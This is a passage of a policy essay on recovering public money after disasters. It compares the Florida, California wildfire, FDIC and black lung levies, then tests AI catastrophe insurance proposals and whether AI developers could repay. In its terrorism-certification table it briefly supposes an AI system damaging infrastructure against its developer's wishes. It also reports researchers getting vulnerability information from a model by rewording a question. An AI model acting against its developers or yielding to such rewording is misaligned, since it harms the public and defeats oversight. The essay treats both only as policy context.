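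A 2024 rule required these companies to post security for everything they were likely to owe. The Labor Department probably has not enforced it, according to Democrats in Congress quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden's Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025). In July 2026 the department proposed letting the financially strongest companies post as little as 10 percent. The law center's main objection, according to *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* (Carter, 2026), is that the government would have to demand more security as a company's finances got worse, which is when the company would find it hardest to provide. The law center is an advocate, but the recent bankruptcies support its point.

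The losses may be growing. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, cites federal findings that 32 percent of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia have black lung, the highest rate since 1978. Miners there now cut through more rock to reach thinner seams of coal, and the rock dust is especially harmful. Each ton of coal may therefore cause more disease than it used to, but the tax on it is the same.

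### How the four levies compare

| | Florida hurricanes | Los Angeles fires | 2023 bank failures | Black lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered the loss | Homeowners and their insurers | Owners of property insured by the FAIR Plan | Large depositors, whom the FDIC protected | Miners and their families |
| Who paid | Most property and casualty policyholders | Property insurers, then customers for up to half | 114 banking organizations | Producers of coal sold in the US |
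| Rate | 1%, later 1.3% of premium | Varied by insurer | 3.36 basis points a quarter, 2.97 in the last | $1.10 or $0.55 a ton, up to 4.4% of price |
| Sum sought | $2.65 billion plus interest | $1 billion | $16.7 billion | No fixed total |
| Collection period | 2007 to 2014 | Began in 2025 | 2024 to 2026 | Since 1978 |
| Latest position | Debt repaid; $9.66 billion in the fund | Cash forecast just under $400 million for July 2025 | Estimated loss covered if all payments arrived; refunds possible | $4.24 billion of borrowing needed in fiscal 2027 |

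Florida's levy was easy to bear because it was spread across many payers, and most people paid less than $80 a year. But a broad base doesn't explain why some levies succeed and others fall short. The FDIC sought more than six times as much as Florida from only 114 payers, and expected to collect it within two years. The black lung fund needs about $205 million for benefits and administration in fiscal 2027, but expects to raise only about $140 million of that from a whole industry.

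Whether the payer base holds its size seems to matter more. The premiums on which Florida can impose its levy have grown from about $38 billion in 2014 to $92 billion. The FDIC's base could not shrink, because the agency fixed it at a past date. Coal companies pay only on domestic sales, which have generally declined since 2008. In 1977 Congress considered letting the Labor Department adjust the coal tax to whatever rate would fully fund the program. An adjustable rate would have helped in the 1980s, when the tax was too low. Later it would have had to rise as sales fell, which could have pushed sales down further.

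In this respect the Act's surcharge looks more like Florida's levy than the coal tax, because the Treasury can recalculate the percentage each year and commercial insurance premiums have been growing. But Florida's experience is reassuring only for small surcharges. Its homeowners never paid more than 2.4 percent for the two levies combined, and they had about eight years to pay. In the earlier examples for the Act, the surcharge could exceed 7 percent and could have to be collected in less than two years.

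None of these losses badly damaged the people and companies that had to pay for them. Many Floridians who paid the assessment had damaged homes, but they were a small part of a statewide base that included every insured driver. California's insurers could still raise the money despite their own fire claims. The large banks were in some danger in March 2023, and the rescue they later paid for helped remove it. Coal companies went bankrupt mostly because demand for coal fell, and only partly, if at all, because of what they owed sick miners.

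The levies also differed in how much choice officials had. The FDIC had to recover its losses and could decide only whom to charge and how quickly. Florida's officials could choose whether to borrow, but after selling bonds they had to keep the assessment going. California's levy needed the regulator's approval, as did each insurer's fee afterward. The coal tax is the most automatic, since companies owe it on every ton without any official having to impose it. It has still raised too little because Congress fixed the rate and seldom changed it.

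Who is owed the money may matter more. Bondholders in Florida and fire victims in California would have noticed quickly if officials had failed to collect, and could have put strong pressure on them. The coal fund owes the US Treasury, and Congress has found it easy to suspend the interest, cut the tax and forgive billions of dollars of the debt. The Treasury would also be the creditor after a terrorist attack. Insurers and their customers would already have their money, so few people would press Congress to enforce the surcharge. The Act's deadlines are a partial safeguard that the coal tax lacks.

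### How much four cases can prove

These cases show that a government can collect billions of dollars after a disaster from people who did not cause it. Florida also shows that voters will put up with a small surcharge for years. This is evidence against the strongest doubts about the Act, such as the idea that no politician would ever enforce the surcharge.

We can learn much less from these four cases about how often such levies succeed, because the sample is small and not random. Governments tend to create levies where they expect the payers to survive, so the table would omit a government that saw a ruined industry and used general taxation instead. Luck also helped, since Florida had no second run of hurricanes and the banks had no second wave of failures while they were paying.

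Several things went wrong with the coal tax at once, and with only one failure to study, there is also no way to tell which mattered most. The rate was too low at the start, interest built up, the industry shrank, companies failed without adequate security, and the disease got worse. Any one of these might have been manageable, although the deficits of the 1980s suggest that the fund would have struggled even if the industry had stayed the same size.

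The biggest gap is that no case involves a sudden disaster that destroyed the industry expected to pay for it. Coal declined over decades for other reasons, and the other payers remained in reasonable financial health. This gap is not very worrying for terrorism, since an attack is unlikely to ruin commercial policyholders across the whole country. It would matter far more for a levy on a few companies in one industry, such as AI developers, if the same event could cause the loss and put them out of business.

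## Proposals for public cover of AI catastrophes, and who would repay

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act does not mention AI, but it would already cover some losses that AI helped to cause, and commercial policyholders would repay the Treasury through the usual surcharges. It would not cover AI accidents, and researchers have proposed several ways to fill that gap.

### What the existing Act would cover

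Certification depends on the intent of the people behind an act, whatever tools they used. The hypothetical cases below show how this applies to AI.

| Event | Could the Treasury Secretary certify it? | Who would bear the insured loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Extremists use an AI model to attack a power grid and force a change of policy | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | Insurers and the Treasury, then commercial policyholders through the surcharge |
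| A gang uses AI to hold hospitals' computers to ransom | Probably not, because the motive is money | Insurers |
| A faulty AI product shuts down thousands of businesses | No, because nobody meant to coerce anyone | Insurers |
| An AI system damages infrastructure against its developer's wishes | Apparently not, because the Act requires an individual who intends to coerce | Insurers |

In the first case, a developer whose model had helped the attackers would pay the same percentage as everyone else. In the earlier example of a $20 billion loss, the Treasury would have to collect $14 billion, or about 4.4 percent of one year's covered premiums. A developer that spent $50 million a year on covered insurance would owe about $2.2 million.

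The government might recover more from that developer in court. Section 107(c) of the Act gives the United States a right of subrogation for the claims it pays. Subrogation means taking over the legal rights of someone whose loss you have paid. For example, if a driver wrecks your car and your insurer pays for the damage, the insurer can sue the driver.

Winning such a case against an AI developer would be hard. In the text that the U.S. Department of the Treasury publishes, certification replaces all state-law claims for injury and property damage with a single federal claim. Federal courts would still mostly apply the law of the state where the attack happened, so the government would usually have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack. The Act does not limit the liability of anyone who knowingly took part, but a developer whose customer misused a model would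 rarely have done so. The repayment formula has no term for money won in court, so it is unclear whether a successful lawsuit would reduce the surcharge.

Insurers may remove some of this cover. The program pays only towards losses that a policy covers, and more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from their business policies. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If such wording spread through the lines of insurance the program covers, the Treasury might have little to pay or recoup even if the Secretary certified an AI-assisted attack.

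### Extending the terrorism model

The main argument for a federal AI backstop is that one failure could hit a large part of the insurance industry at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by authors from insurers, AI companies and universities. A serious defect in one of those models could lead thousands of businesses to make claims at the same time. Insurers could not protect themselves by spreading their policies across regions or industries, as they do with fires and storms.

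Few of the AI proposals deal with recoupment. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover: compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. The abstract lists the terrorism program among the models for this proposal but does not mention recoupment.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a "TRIP for AI," named after the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which would copy the Treasury's yearly loss-scenario exercise. They describe the program's recoupment surcharge accurately but do not suggest one for AI. Their proposal would be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and it would supply loss estimates that any later backstop would need. The legislation that CSIS discusses also deals more with information than with payment.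 For example, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Trout and colleagues credit the terrorism program with giving insurers the confidence to cover terrorism again. But they call it a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. "Straight subsidy" is too strong, because policyholders would have to repay the Treasury in full after most attacks. Their worry about incentives is reasonable, though. Under a similar scheme for AI, commercial policyholders in general would repay the money, so an AI developer would save very little by making its models safer.

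The clearest recent plan to apply recoupment to a new risk concerns cyberattacks. In May, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, sent the Treasury a public comment, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), asking it to recommend a separate federal reinsurance program for cyber insurance. The government would recover its payments through a surcharge on policies after a loss. FDD prefers this to advance premiums, at least in the program's first years, because nobody has enough claims data to set premiums accurately. Supporters of the terrorism program make the same argument.

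The cyber program would start paying when losses from one incident passed a threshold, without requiring a finding about anyone's motives. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025), the memo behind the comment, suggests a threshold of claims equal to half of the whole market's yearly premiums. A small board of experts would decide which claims belonged to the same incident, which can be difficult when many attackers exploit one software flaw. Insurers would bear losses up to a set amount and perhaps 10 percent of the rest. The program would cap federal payments, exclude war, and leave incidents of $50 billion or more to special action by the government.

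This trigger would suit AI accidents better than certification does, but lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as an AI loss. CSIS warns that a vague definition could keep a program in court for a decade. It cites a dispute over whether a policy's war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. That case involved about $1.4 billion and settled only in January 2024.

The cyber plan is weaker on who would repay, because FDD's comment does not specify which policies would carry the surcharge. If only cyber policies did, the base would be small, since cyber premiums total a little over $14 billion a year worldwide. Even if all of those premiums were in the United States, a 10 percent surcharge would take about seven years to recover $10 billion. By comparison, $10 billion is about 3 percent of one year's premiums in the lines that the terrorism program covers. An AI program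 would also have to choose which policies to charge, and its base would be even smaller if it charged only policies written specifically for AI. Few businesses buy these policies yet, and the policies generally pay out no more than $25 million to $50 million.

FDD partly answers the worry about moral hazard by arguing that an insurer that accepted badly protected customers, hoping for a federal rescue, would probably go broke on everyday claims first, because the same precautions work against small and large attacks. Software updates and reliable backups, for example, limited the damage from NotPetya and also help against ordinary ransomware. That overlap may not exist for AI, since a company can stop its chatbot from promising false refunds without making its models harder to use for building a weapon.

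### Leaving developers fully liable

A broad surcharge would make ordinary businesses repay losses that AI companies caused. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly objects that state compensation in general leaves the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. One response is to offer no public cover and make developers pay for all the harm they cause.

The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting. Someone who uses dynamite must pay for the damage even if they were careful, a rule called strict liability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes applying this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models in its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). In its summary of the bill (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot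 prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defense of negligence, the ordinary rule, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has, so a developer may worry no more about a $1 trillion disaster than about one just large enough to bankrupt it. Weil proposes charging developers heavily for near misses, while they can still pay. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage in a way that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. A court could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the larger disaster.

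Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. The most dangerous risks might also produce few near misses. After a near miss, judges and juries would have to guess the odds case by case, and developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety. The guessing seems the hardest problem. In the example, the award would fall to $10 million if the jury put the odds at 1 in 10,000, and nobody could show which figure was right.

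Private insurance could add to the money developers have themselves. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making liability insurance compulsory, partly because insurers with their own money at stake would check developers' safety work closely. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied the record of cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will do much to regulate AI. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted," according to CSIS, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming. Their evidence comes from ordinary claims, so we can infer little from it about losses of tens of billions of dollars.

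If the largest losses remained uninsured and there were no public cover, the victims would bear whatever the developer could not pay, and there would be no federal advance to recoup. A government would probably help the victims anyway, as Trout points out, but it would then have no agreed way to recover the money.

### Charging developers in advance

Trout would therefore have the state openly promise cover and charge for it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, first deals with disasters that private insurers could handle. Borrowing from nuclear law, he would make developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, which would have to carry insurance. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay by itself. Trout thinks a cap far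 above $200 billion would add little, since developers would respond by scaling back their work rather than taking more care.

He argues that the insurance should be compulsory because the developers that get ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and so are the least likely to buy enough cover by choice. A premium turns a distant and uncertain cost into a bill they have to pay now.

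For risks too large for any insurer, Trout proposes a federal AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, measured by computing power and the efficiency of the training methods. The fee would reflect the estimated risk. By contrast, the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity depended only on maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run the plants more safely.

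The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be and survey experts, including developers, about how likely it was. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the experts expect 10 percent of the group to call a certain disaster likely, and 30 percent do. Those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The ratio of the actual share to the predicted share is three, and in the standard version the bonus depends on the logarithm of that ratio. The method relies on the assumption that people who hold an opinion usually think others underestimate how common it is. If so, an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus.

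Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, because a low estimate would cut their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining companies that collude. These safeguards encourage honest answers, but honest experts can still be badly wrong. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from one training run at 1 in 1,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $10 million. Terrorism insurers also struggle to estimate probabilities, even though they have past attacks to study.

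The plan also leaves open who would pay if the disaster happened. Trout suggests spending the fees on work in the public interest, including safety research. The government would top up developers' contributions to research projects, and add more when several companies supported the same one. Under his proposed formula, the government would add $12 million if four companies gave $1 million each, but nothing if one company gave $4 million. This could reduce the risk, but money spent on research would not be available to pay claims. The Treasury would have to borrow after a disaster, and Trout's paper does not provide for recouping the money later, so taxpayers would presumably repay the loan. He accepts that nobody could pay in the very worst cases, since a catastrophe that destroyed society would also destroy the government.

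### Making developers owe money after a loss

Another option is to have developers agree in advance to pay after a catastrophe. Owners of US nuclear reactors do this under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must pay a "retrospective premium", including those that had nothing to do with the accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
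|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | All operators, up to $158.0 million for each reactor | About $15.0 billion |
| Extra charge | All operators, up to 5 percent more, or $7.9 million for each reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Beyond that | Congress must consider whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

The totals use the Congressional Research Service's (2025) count of 95 reactors. Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, roughly its size before the latest inflation adjustment. They also describe the government as covering losses above that layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a looser commitment, under which Congress only has to decide whether more help is needed.

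NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) limits the standard yearly payment toward an operator's share to $24.7 million per reactor. A full assessment would therefore take more than six years to collect and bring in about $2.3 billion a year, so someone might have to advance money to the victims. The statute, as published by OpenJurist, bars the government from charging an operator more than its share of the actual claims and lets the NRC accept smaller yearly payments case by case.

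Two features protect the scheme from some of the coal tax's problems. The NRC must adjust the maximum for inflation at least every five years, and the 2023 adjustment raised it by about 21 percent. Operators must also prove every year that they could pay, for example with a surety bond, a letter of credit, money in escrow, or financial statements showing they have enough cash. The scheme is cheap for operators in normal years. The first layer costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year, and the second costs almost nothing until there is an accident.

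No accident has led to a retrospective premium. Claims from Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious accident at a US commercial reactor, stayed within the first layer. So the nuclear scheme, like the terrorism surcharge, shows how to write such an obligation into law, but not whether those who owe the money would pay it.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a federal framework for AI modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS also prefers this model to the terrorism program, because developers and insurers would lose their own money before the government lost any. It describes an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry layer in the low tens of billions of dollars. Congress would prepare the program now but wait for better data on AI losses before setting its terms. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form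 a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear companies have done, which would give members a strong reason to inspect one another's safety work.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) goes further in making developers pay for one another. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damage, all the others would owe the rest. Their shares would depend on how risky they were, judged by measures such as computing power used and AI revenue. If a disaster cost $60 billion and the company responsible could pay $20 billion, four other companies with risk shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion.

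Friedman wants this threat to make companies watch each other and share safety tools. A company might take more risks if its rivals have to cover for it, so his main safeguard is to make the company responsible use up its own money first. He recognizes that this could backfire if it bankrupted a company with valuable safety expertise, or if a less careful company bought what was left. In that case, rivals could step in sooner and treat their payments as loans, which the company responsible would repay over time. This is close to recoupment, except that competitors would advance the money instead of the Treasury.

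The plan has two weaknesses that the terrorism surcharge avoids. A court must first find a company liable, which could take years, whereas the Treasury can pay insurers and bill policyholders without proving that any company was at fault. Friedman's article also sets no limit on what each company could owe, while a nuclear operator knows its maximum in advance. A limit would be easy to add, but victims would again bear any losses above it unless the government covered them.

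The small number of AI developers is harder to fix. Nuclear operators would divide the $15 billion cost among 95 reactors. If six AI companies split the same amount, each would owe $2.5 billion. If the company that caused the disaster could pay nothing, the other five would owe $3 billion each.

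## Whether AI developers could still pay after a catastrophe

Splitting the cost of a catastrophe among a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) works only if most of them stay in business. Unlike the policyholders who would pay the terrorism surcharge, these developers all sell similar products, so the catastrophe might also ruin them.

Repayment could fail in four ways:

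- The company responsible goes bankrupt.
- Customers and investors abandon the whole industry.
- The government halts or bans the activity that the levy taxes.
- The loss is more than even a healthy industry could repay.

Although several of these could happen at once, they are worth separating because surviving rivals might make up for one developer's bankruptcy but not for a ban.

### A $50 billion bill

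Suppose the Treasury pays $50 billion towards insured losses from an AI disaster, and Congress wants to recover it through a levy on AI revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four quarters like that would bring in $68 billion, so a 5 percent levy on Anthropic alone would raise $3.4 billion a year. Recovering the $50 billion would take about 15 years, or about 29 if the disaster halved Anthropic's revenue. A 5 percent levy on the $319.2 billion of premiums in the terrorism program's insurance lines would recover it in about three years.

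OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Including OpenAI brings the two companies' combined annual revenue to $108 billion, but this figure is only approximate because they count revenue differently.

These estimates leave out interest. If the Treasury borrowed the $50 billion at an assumed rate of 4 percent, it would owe $2 billion in interest in the first year.

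| Who pays the 5% levy | Annual revenue or premiums | Levy raises each year | Years to repay, no interest | Years to repay at 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $3.4 billion | 14.7 | 22.6 |
| Anthropic, revenue halved | $34 billion | $1.7 billion | 29.4 | never |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $108 billion | $5.4 billion | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue halved | $54 billion | $2.7 billion | 18.5 | 34.4 |
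| Commercial policyholders | $319.2 billion | $16.0 billion | 3.1 | 3.4 |

If Anthropic paid alone and its revenue halved, the levy would not cover the interest, and the debt would grow every year, much as the black lung fund's did. If Congress also copied the Act's 140 percent rule, Anthropic would owe $70 billion, which would take about 21 years to pay even at full revenue and without interest.

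A higher rate would recover the money faster but would be harder for developers to bear. To recover $50 billion from the two developers in three years, the government would have to take about 15 percent of their revenue. Anthropic's operating margin was also 15 percent in the third quarter, but after share-based pay and some charitable costs that the figure leaves out, the company had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI had an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the quarter, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Developers could raise their prices to cover the levy, but competition is pushing prices down. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

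All these figures depend heavily on revenue growth. If Anthropic's revenue rose by 20 percent a year, the 5 percent levy would recover $50 billion within eight years, before interest. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, $1.4 billion, the same levy would have taken nearly 180 years. A levy's designers would have to plan for revenue that grew twelvefold in a year and might shrink just as fast.

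### When the responsible company goes bankrupt

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people and companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. In another example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

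In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. An accident causes a loss L and has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best choice for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A company with assets y, less than L, cannot lose more than y. If it must pay for any harm it causes and is indifferent to risk, it minimizes x + p(x)y. Each reduction in the probability is worth less to the company than to society, so the company spends too little on care.

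Suppose a developer has $60 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster, and a $1 billion safety program would cut the chance of that disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The program would reduce expected losses by $2 billion, so it is worth paying for. But the developer can't lose more than its $60 billion, so the program would save it only 1 percent of that, or $600 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip it.

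A recoupment levy would not correct this. If a disaster would cost the company everything it had, the company could not pay the Treasury's levy as well, so it could ignore the levy when deciding how much to spend on safety.

Shavell finds that the incentive to take care is stronger under a negligence rule, because a party that takes proper care is not liable. In the example, spending $1 billion on the program would free the developer from a 2 percent chance of losing $60 billion, an expected loss of $1.2 billion, so the developer would now pay for it. This depends on courts being able to determine what proper care is, which would be difficult for a new technology. A levy that every developer owes regardless of fault does not provide this added incentive.

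Companies also have less reason to insure when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. If a person with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements, both of which secure the money before a disaster. He examines them further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

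Some developers now have a lot of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could therefore pay a $50 billion bill several times over today.

It is much less certain that Anthropic could pay after a disaster. Nolan reports that it has committed to $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Together these come to more than $1 trillion, about seven times its cash and credit at the end of September. Anthropic presumably expects to pay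 most of that from future sales. If sales collapsed, its suppliers would still expect payment, and banks often stop lending on a credit line when the borrower is in trouble.

### Where a levy would rank in bankruptcy

If a developer went bankrupt, lenders with collateral would be paid from the assets pledged to them. Certain unsecured claims would come next, in an order set by Congress. govinfo's *Priorities*, the official text of section 507 of the Bankruptcy Code, lists these claims, which include the costs of the bankruptcy, some wages and certain taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors, including many suppliers and most people suing over the disaster, would then share what was left before shareholders received anything.

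The Treasury would therefore want courts to treat the levy as a tax. An excise tax on a transaction gets eighth priority if the company's return was last due within the three years before it filed for bankruptcy. But courts interpret these priorities narrowly, as *In re National Steel* explains. The Code does not define "excise tax", and *Circumstances in Which a Fee is an Excise Tax Entitled to Priority* (Hammel, 2018) says government bodies therefore spend a lot of effort arguing in court that their fees are taxes.

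Congress cannot guarantee priority just by calling the levy a tax. In *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators of Utah, Inc.* (1996), the government was trying to collect a charge, labeled a tax in the tax code, on companies that put too little money into their pension plans. The U.S. Supreme Court looked at how the charge worked, decided it was a penalty, and ranked the government with the ordinary unsecured creditors. Broadly, a tax raises money to support the government, while a penalty punishes someone for breaking the law. A federal appeals court applied the same test in *United States v. Juvenile Shoe Corp. of America*.

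Judges can disagree about how to apply the test. Case summaries from the American Bankruptcy Institute include an Ohio dispute over the payment people owed for not having health insurance. The bankruptcy court ruled that the payment was neither a tax measured by income or receipts nor an excise tax on a transaction. An appeals panel disagreed in 2022 because the payment was a percentage of household income. The summaries also include a Maryland ruling that a similar charge on employers was an excise tax with priority.

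On this reasoning, a flat percentage of every developer's revenue would probably count as a tax, because it would raise money regardless of wrongdoing. A charge only on the company that caused the disaster would look more like a punishment. Charges based on each company's risk, as Friedman proposes, would be harder to classify. Congress could avoid the argument by stating in the Bankruptcy Code where the levy ranks.

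Treating the levy as a tax would help the Treasury at the expense of other creditors, including victims. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $30 billion left to divide between the Treasury, which is owed $10 billion, and victims, who have $90 billion of uninsured claims. If the levy is a tax, the Treasury gets all $10 billion and the victims share $20 billion, or about 22 cents on the dollar. If it is an ordinary claim, everyone gets 30 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $27 billion and the Treasury $3 billion. After a disaster, officials might not want to insist that the Treasury be paid first.

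The ranking matters less for a levy on revenue, though, because a company that files for bankruptcy owes the levy only on sales it has already made. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 5 percent levy would be $850 million a quarter. Even if the Treasury collected all of one unpaid quarter, almost all of the $50 billion would still depend on future sales.

A fixed bill based on a company's size before the disaster, like the FDIC's charge on past deposits, would give the Treasury a much larger claim. It could also push more companies into bankruptcy, because it would not shrink with their sales.

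If the bankrupt company kept operating, the levy on its new sales might rank above its old tax debts. An IRS memo discusses a similar question about taxes on a bankrupt company's pension plan. The agency's staff wanted to treat those taxes as costs arising during the bankruptcy, which rank above older taxes. If a rival bought the company's models instead, the rival would owe the levy on future sales. Repayment could therefore continue after a bankruptcy, as long as people still wanted to buy the product.

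### When customers and investors leave

AI developers might be unable to pay a shared levy after a catastrophe, because even companies that had done nothing wrong could lose customers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Companies list even unlikely dangers in these filings, so the warning is only weak evidence that this will happen.

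Anthropic's revenue could also drop suddenly because much of it comes from a small number of customers and distribution channels. Its large customers include Microsoft and SpaceX, and the company says losing even one large customer could hurt it.

Developers that lose money also depend on investors. OpenAI recently completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, which would cover about three months of operating losses at the current rate. If investors refused to put in more, OpenAI would probably have to buy less computing power and would then have less to sell, so levy receipts could fall even if its customers wanted to stay.

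There is mild evidence that investors do not panic easily. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that on their first day of trading, in November, the company's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Computer failures were also widespread that week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration.

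AI may have contributed to such failures indirectly, because AI tools are finding security flaws faster and the rush to fix them can cause new faults. But the Trump administration said that nothing linked the latest outages, and few investors would have blamed AI developers for them. We can therefore infer very little from investors' behavior that week about how they would react to a disaster that an AI model had clearly caused.

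### When the government stops the activity

The government seems very unlikely to ban commercial insurance after a terrorist attack, but it might well restrict AI after an AI disaster. It has already done so over a much less serious problem. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, who had found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from one of the models by rewording a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too.

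The order does not seem to have done Anthropic lasting financial damage, since its revenue rose 47 percent in the following quarter. A ban after a real catastrophe would probably be broader and last longer. If the government stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from selling AI for a year, it would lose $5.4 billion in levy payments, and at 4 percent interest the unpaid debt would grow by $2 billion.

How much revenue a ban would cut off depends on what the levy charges for. After a disaster, the government might forbid companies to train more powerful models but let them keep selling existing ones. A levy on sales would still bring in money. But if Congress sought repayment through a fee on each large training run, like the one Trout proposes charging in advance, it would collect nothing.

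The government would also have a conflict of interest, because one part of it would need AI companies to keep earning money while another part was deciding whether to shut them down. A debt of $50 billion is small for the federal government, so it probably would not stop officials from banning something they thought could kill many people, but it might influence a closer decision, such as whether to end a temporary pause. Nationalization, which *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the political risks to Anthropic, would leave the government owning a company that owed it money.

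### When the loss is simply too large

Even an industry that kept all its customers might be unable to repay a big enough loss. If revenue stays level, a levy can never repay a debt whose yearly interest is larger than the levy's yearly receipts. The largest debt it could support is therefore its annual receipts divided by the interest rate. At 4 percent interest, a 5 percent levy would have these limits:

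| Who pays the 5% levy | Largest debt it could support |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue halved | $67.5 billion |
| Anthropic | $85 billion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $135 billion |
| Commercial policyholders | $399 billion |

At these limits the levy would cover the interest but never repay the debt, so the practical limits are lower. If revenue grew by 2 percent a year, each limit would double, and if its growth matched the interest rate, there would be no limit, although repayment might take generations.

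A federal payment of $1 trillion would be far more than the two developers could repay. Interest alone would be $40 billion a year, or 37 percent of their combined revenue. Anthropic warns in its filing that the entire insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A cap like the one in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act would keep the debt manageable, but victims would bear the losses above it.

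### The case that developers could pay

The two companies in the examples so far sell mainly AI, but some of their competitors belong to much larger businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Microsoft made about the same in the year to June 2025. Either could have covered the $50 billion with about six months' profit. Their combined revenue in those years was about $630 billion, so a 5 percent levy on all of it would have recovered the money in less than two years, faster than the same levy on commercial insurance.

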